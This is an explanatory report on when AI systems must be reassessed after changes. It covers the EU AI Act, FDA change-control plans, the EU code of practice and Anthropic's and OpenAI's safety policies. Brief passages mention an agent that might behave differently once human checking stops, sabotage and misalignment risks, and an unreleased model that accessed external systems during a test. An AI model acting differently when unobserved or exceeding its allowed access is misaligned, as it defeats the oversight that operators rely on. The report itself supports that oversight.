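When the office agent gets a new model, for example, the operator could run the standard tests and then let the agent only draft emails, with an employee checking and sending each one. If 50 drafts a day involved private appointments, 300 clean drafts would take six working days and support an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate. The operator might then let the agent send emails to colleagues. Emails to people outside the company could wait for 3,000 clean drafts, which would take 60 working days, or fewer if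 some of the runs used simulated appointments. The prompt should stay the same throughout, because an agent told during the trial that an employee would check every draft might behave differently once the checking stopped.

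## Laws and company policies on reassessing changed AI systems

Under the EU's AI Act, the office could give its agent a new model without repeating any of these tests. The Act requires a new assessment only after certain changes to "high-risk" systems, and an agent that moves meetings is not normally high-risk. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, high-risk systems are AI safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, and some have written voluntary policies.

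### Substantial modification in the AI Act

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider, usually the company that developed it, must complete a conformity assessment. This checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy, and it becomes the baseline for judging later changes. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains how Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification". It is a change to a system already on the market or in service that meets two conditions:

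- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

After such a change, the system needs a new conformity assessment, even if the current user keeps using it and nobody resells it (Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*). If someone other than the provider makes the change, that person or company becomes the new provider under Article 25 and takes on the provider's duties.

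The Act's explanatory text is slightly broader than the definition. The European Commission's *Recital 128* refers to a change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture, but the definition requires an actual effect on compliance. A recital can help interpret an article but can't override it. The recital's test is better because a company can apply it before it knows whether the change affects compliance.

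The new assessment can reuse earlier work. Schnurr points to the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, under which a manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect. This is similar to reopening only some nodes of a HAZOP. The approach should work well for a change to a log or a payment limit, but after a change of model a provider would struggle to show that any aspect of the system's behaviour was unaffected.

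### Five changes to a hiring tool

Schnurr's main example is a retailer that buys a high-risk system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department then feeds it attendance and performance data, uses it to choose existing employees for promotion, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. If the vendor's assessment did not anticipate any of this, the changes are likely to be a substantial modification, and the retailer would become the provider. Schnurr leaves four milder changes open:

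- The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies, not just entry-level ones.
- It retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor supplied.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version.

Changes to the settings are the easiest to defend as planned, since the vendor built the settings for customers to use. But the vendor should have tested the range that customers can choose. If it tested only the default cut-off, its tests don't cover the retailer's choice, even though the software allows it. The new model is the strongest reason for a new assessment, as it would be for the office agent.

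A vendor can reduce the number of later assessments by describing many possible changes in the first one. This is useful if the vendor has tested those changes, but listing untested ones would only make them look planned when no one has examined them.

### Dates and guidance

These duties are law but do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 and August 2027, but a July 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as National Law Review reports.

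Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* says the rules apply to systems in service before those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though it notes some uncertainty about public authorities. Operators therefore don't have to reassess every old system at once, but they have a reason to avoid changing old systems or to describe a large change as a small one.

The European Commission has so far clarified the surrounding rules more than the term "substantial modification" itself. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, concern whether a system is high-risk. In June, Schnurr was still waiting for the Commission's guidance on substantial modification.

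The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, has a very similar definition. In July, the European Commission published non-binding guidance on the law with 67 practical examples (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). According to Schnurr, an earlier draft tells companies to ask whether an update opens new routes for attack, makes new kinds of attack possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk. An operator could ask the same questions about a new tool. But the guidance covers only cybersecurity, so it would help little with a hiring tool that has become less fair.

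### Changes approved in advance

The AI Act's definition of "substantial modification" excludes changes that the provider planned in the first assessment. Article 43(4) makes this explicit for systems that keep learning after release, whose changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more structured version called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. After that, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

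Suppose a manufacturer sells software that flags patients with a high risk of complications after surgery. Its invented plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Expected changes | Retrain once a year on recent patients from the same kinds of hospital; keep the same inputs and purpose |
| Testing | Use patients left out of the training data; release the update only if it flags at least 85% of those who had complications, overall and in each age group |
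| Expected effects | Better accuracy overall, but possibly more missed complications in small age groups, which the limit for each group should catch |

In the first year, the retrained software flags 88% overall and more than 85% in every group, so the manufacturer releases it. In the second year, it flags 90% overall but only 79% of patients over 80, so the manufacturer keeps the old version. In the third year, a hospital wants to use the software for children. The plan does not cover this, so the manufacturer needs a new review.

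The FDA approves the plan only once, so it would have to examine the size of the tests as well as the 85% limit. Suppose an update really flags only 80% of the over-80s with complications. If the test includes 20 such patients, the update passes when it flags at least 17, which happens about 41% of the time. With 200 such patients, it has to flag at least 170, and the chance of passing falls to about 4%.

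A plan can also be sound for one device but cause problems in another. Schnurr describes a hospital where a system like this one passes its risk scores to an anaesthesia adviser and a ward alarm, both from other suppliers. The alarm has tighter limits for high-risk patients. Suppose the old version flagged 200 patients in every 1,000 and a more accurate update flags 150. Fifty more patients in every 1,000 now get the looser alarm limits, which the alarm's supplier chose using the old scores. The update followed its plan and nobody changed the alarm, but the alarm may now miss patients who are getting worse. The plan should therefore require the manufacturer to tell the suppliers of connected systems about each update, so that they can check their own limits.

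For the office agent, a plan could allow a newer model from the same supplier if it passes a fixed set of tests. This would save time, but a fixed set can miss a new model's mistakes, so plans are better suited to narrow, repeated changes such as annual retraining.

### The EU code of practice for general-purpose models

Since August 2025, the AI Act has also imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models. Developers whose models could cause "systemic" risks, meaning very large-scale harm, can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) to demonstrate compliance. Signing the code is voluntary, and the duties apply whether or not a developer signs.

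A signatory gives the EU's AI Office a model report explaining why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined". The code's examples of such grounds include:

- one of the conditions that the developer listed in advance as undermining the justification has come about
- the model's abilities, tendencies or means of acting have materially changed, for example through more training, more tools or more computing power for each answer
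- its uses, or the systems that include it, have materially changed
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one
- new evidence suggests that the earlier tests were materially inaccurate

New tools and new uses therefore both count if their effect is material. The clause on similar models is valuable because it can require developers to look for the same fault after a failure at another developer. Anthropic searched its own test records only after OpenAI reported an incident. This clause would make such a search part of the normal procedure.

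If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must complete a full risk assessment and update the report before putting the changed version on the market. If reassessment is required on other grounds, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" to do this. As under the Blue Guide, it can keep the parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

A developer must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's abilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at trigger points that it chooses, such as a certain amount of training or a wider group of users. It must also reassess its whole safety framework at least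 once a year.

The six-month rule does not cover older models once the developer has more capable ones on the market. So an operator that stays on an old version to avoid surprises may depend on a report with no scheduled update. The other grounds for updating the report still apply, but someone at the developer has to notice when they arise.

### How Anthropic's and OpenAI's triggers have changed

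Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy "the voluntary framework we use to mitigate catastrophic risks". The first version, from September 2023, required new evaluations every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training compute that also accounts for better methods. Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it finished one round three days late and decided to extend the interval to six months because rushing made the evaluations worse.

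The formula for revalidations gives a rough idea of when a longer interval is worthwhile. If evaluations every three months find half of the changes that matter, evaluations every six months have to find 80% to leave the same average number undetected. Anthropic gives no figures showing whether the longer interval achieved this. It admitted that some of its earlier evaluations left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best.

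Another change dealt with a threshold that was hard to judge. Once a model became capable enough at AI research, the policy required a detailed case about the risk of misaligned models, meaning ones that pursue goals their developer did not intend. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but said ruling it out was becoming difficult and more subjective than the company would like. Anthropic had already promised to report on sabotage risks for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Comparing two models still takes judgement, but it is easier than proving that one lacks a dangerous ability.

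Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. It introduced a Risk Report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Each report covers all public models and any internal models that Anthropic decides could add significant risk. In April, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, request outside reviews of these reports. Version 3.3, from 26 May, revised the approach to updates between reports when an individual model's risks change.

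The commitments behind the reports have also changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause development even when the policy does not require it. This freedom gives outsiders no commitment to check, unlike a promise to pause under stated conditions.

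OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major breakthrough occurred. The April 2025 version placed more weight on how people would use the model. It applied to new frontier models, to agents that substantially extended what AI could do, and to significant changes in deployment that meant existing reports no longer reasonably applied. The later version is closer to management of change, because a new feature can require a new review even if the model stays the same.

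In May 2026, OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the EU code and a Californian law on frontier AI. OpenAI (2026) says its earlier Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. Under the new framework, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may no longer hold. This record resembles Leveson's list of assumptions, but it helps only if somebody monitors the conditions. OpenAI also treats a single measurement of a model's abilities as a minimum, since better software around the model may bring out more.

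For its most capable models, OpenAI considers at least every six months whether to update its reports under the EU rules, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. OpenAI also revises a report if further training changes a model's abilities or if new integrations increase the risk, and it assesses the framework itself every year.

Within three months, an incident that could not have waited for a yearly assessment led OpenAI to change its rules again. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that on 18 August, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI announced tighter controls on networks and permissions and said it was rewriting its safety rules. OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form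 of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards.

### The triggers compared

In the table, "material" and "substantial" changes still depend on the company's own judgement.

| Event | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EU code, models with systemic risk | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model change | New assessment if the change is substantial | Updated report if material; before release if deliberate | Regular Risk Report, or an update between reports | Updated report if further training changes abilities |
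| New tool | Same test as for a model change | Named as an example, if material | Regular report or update | Updated report if a new integration increases risk |
| Wider permission | Same test; not named | Counts if it materially changes what the model can do | Regular report or update | Depends on the effect on risk |
| New environment | New purpose counts; recital names a new operating system | Material changes in use or integration count | Regular report or update | Counts if it undermines the recorded justification |
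| Elapsed time | No interval in Article 43(4) | Six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Three to six months | Six months for the most capable models |
| Incident | Monitoring and reporting duties, but no automatic new assessment | Serious incidents and near misses count, including those of similar models | Regular report or update | Findings feed into risk assessment |
| Legal force | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Voluntary policy | Partly a voluntary policy, partly a way to meet binding laws |

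Wider permissions are the easiest change to overlook because none of the columns lists them separately. An administrator can extend the office agent's access from one team's calendar to the whole company's without adding a tool or changing the model. A careful reader would count this as a change in what the agent can do, but a busy administrator may not think to ask whether it counts.

### An operator who adds tools to someone else's model

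Most operators license a model instead of training one, then connect tools and write a prompt, as the office did with its calendar agent. The EU code does not apply to them because it covers model developers and excludes AI systems. A developer should consider the software that others will foreseeably build around its model, but it can't examine every customer's email tool.

OpenAI's framework is also limited to severe harms, such as an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An email that reveals a colleague's medical appointment is far below that level, so the event that made the office agent's review wrong would not lead the developer to do a new assessment. The operator has no duty under the AI Act's modification rule either, since the agent is not high-risk.

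This changes if the personnel department uses the agent to rank job applicants. According to Schnurr, a company that builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose system becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it has not altered the model. The classification is less clear if staff only ask a general assistant to summarise CVs and then rank the applicants themselves. A provider can classify a system as not high-risk if the system performs only a preparatory task and poses no significant risk. But a summary that omits an applicant's best qualification could determine how staff rank that applicant.

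An agent might also start comparing applicants as a step towards filling a vacancy, without anyone having chosen a high-risk purpose. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines extend the high-risk rules to connected and agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. This helps with classification, but Schnurr still wants guidance on whether the agent's developer or the company using it is responsible.

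A general-purpose system has no initial conformity assessment, which also makes it difficult to compare the changed system with an assessed baseline. The operator may have to write the first description of the system, including its tools, permissions and intended users, before it can tell whether a later change matters.

The Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider, and a developer with thousands of customers may be unable to see what they have built. If a customer's modification creates a high-risk system, the original provider must normally give the customer information and technical access. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Schnurr finds it unclear whether a provider that has done this must still help under a separate rule on components of high-risk systems.

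That separate rule requires a written agreement between the supplier and the provider of the high-risk system. An operator in this position should use the agreement to get notice of model changes, a description of what changed, and access to the old version during testing. An operator outside the high-risk rules can ask for the same terms, but a small customer may have little power to get them.

### The case against tighter triggers

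Reviewing every change would take a lot of staff time. If an operator makes three changes a week and each review takes two working days, the reviews take 312 working days a year, more than one full-time employee can work. If only one change in ten needs a full review, the total is about 31 days. Reviewing trivial changes also leaves less time for dangerous ones. Critics of six-monthly reports similarly argue that a fixed schedule takes safety engineers away from their work to write documents about models whose risks have not changed. The exceptions in the EU code address part of this objection.

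Delaying a fix until a system has been reassessed can itself be dangerous. Suppose an agent has a security flaw, and each week there is a 2% chance that someone exploits it. If a new assessment takes six weeks, the chance of an attack during the wait is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. Installing the fix immediately would be safer unless the fix was quite likely to cause equally serious harm. The Blue Guide allows companies to treat software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance, but someone still has to decide whether an update affects compliance. Even a change to ordinary code can cause harm, as xAI's July update to Grok did.

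A fast route for urgent fixes deals with much of this problem. The operator could install the fix after a short standard test, withdraw the agent's riskiest permissions for a few days, and finish the review afterwards. A plan approved in advance could define which fixes qualify, so nobody has to argue over that during an attack. The operator would also need to check how often staff used the fast route, since they could start calling ordinary changes urgent.

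Schnurr worries that a very broad reading of "substantial modification" would discourage companies from improving their systems. He wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, although the views are his own. These companies would benefit from a narrower reading, but the concern is still reasonable. A provider that faces a full assessment for every improvement may save up its changes and release them together, which makes it harder to find the cause when something goes wrong.

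He would leave routine updates outside the rule, and suggests that the AI Office consider periodically checking whether many small updates have together become substantial. He acknowledges that this would add work. But it would take far less work than fully assessing every update, and it would catch combinations that separate reviews miss, like the three changes that together overfilled the refinery's surge tank.
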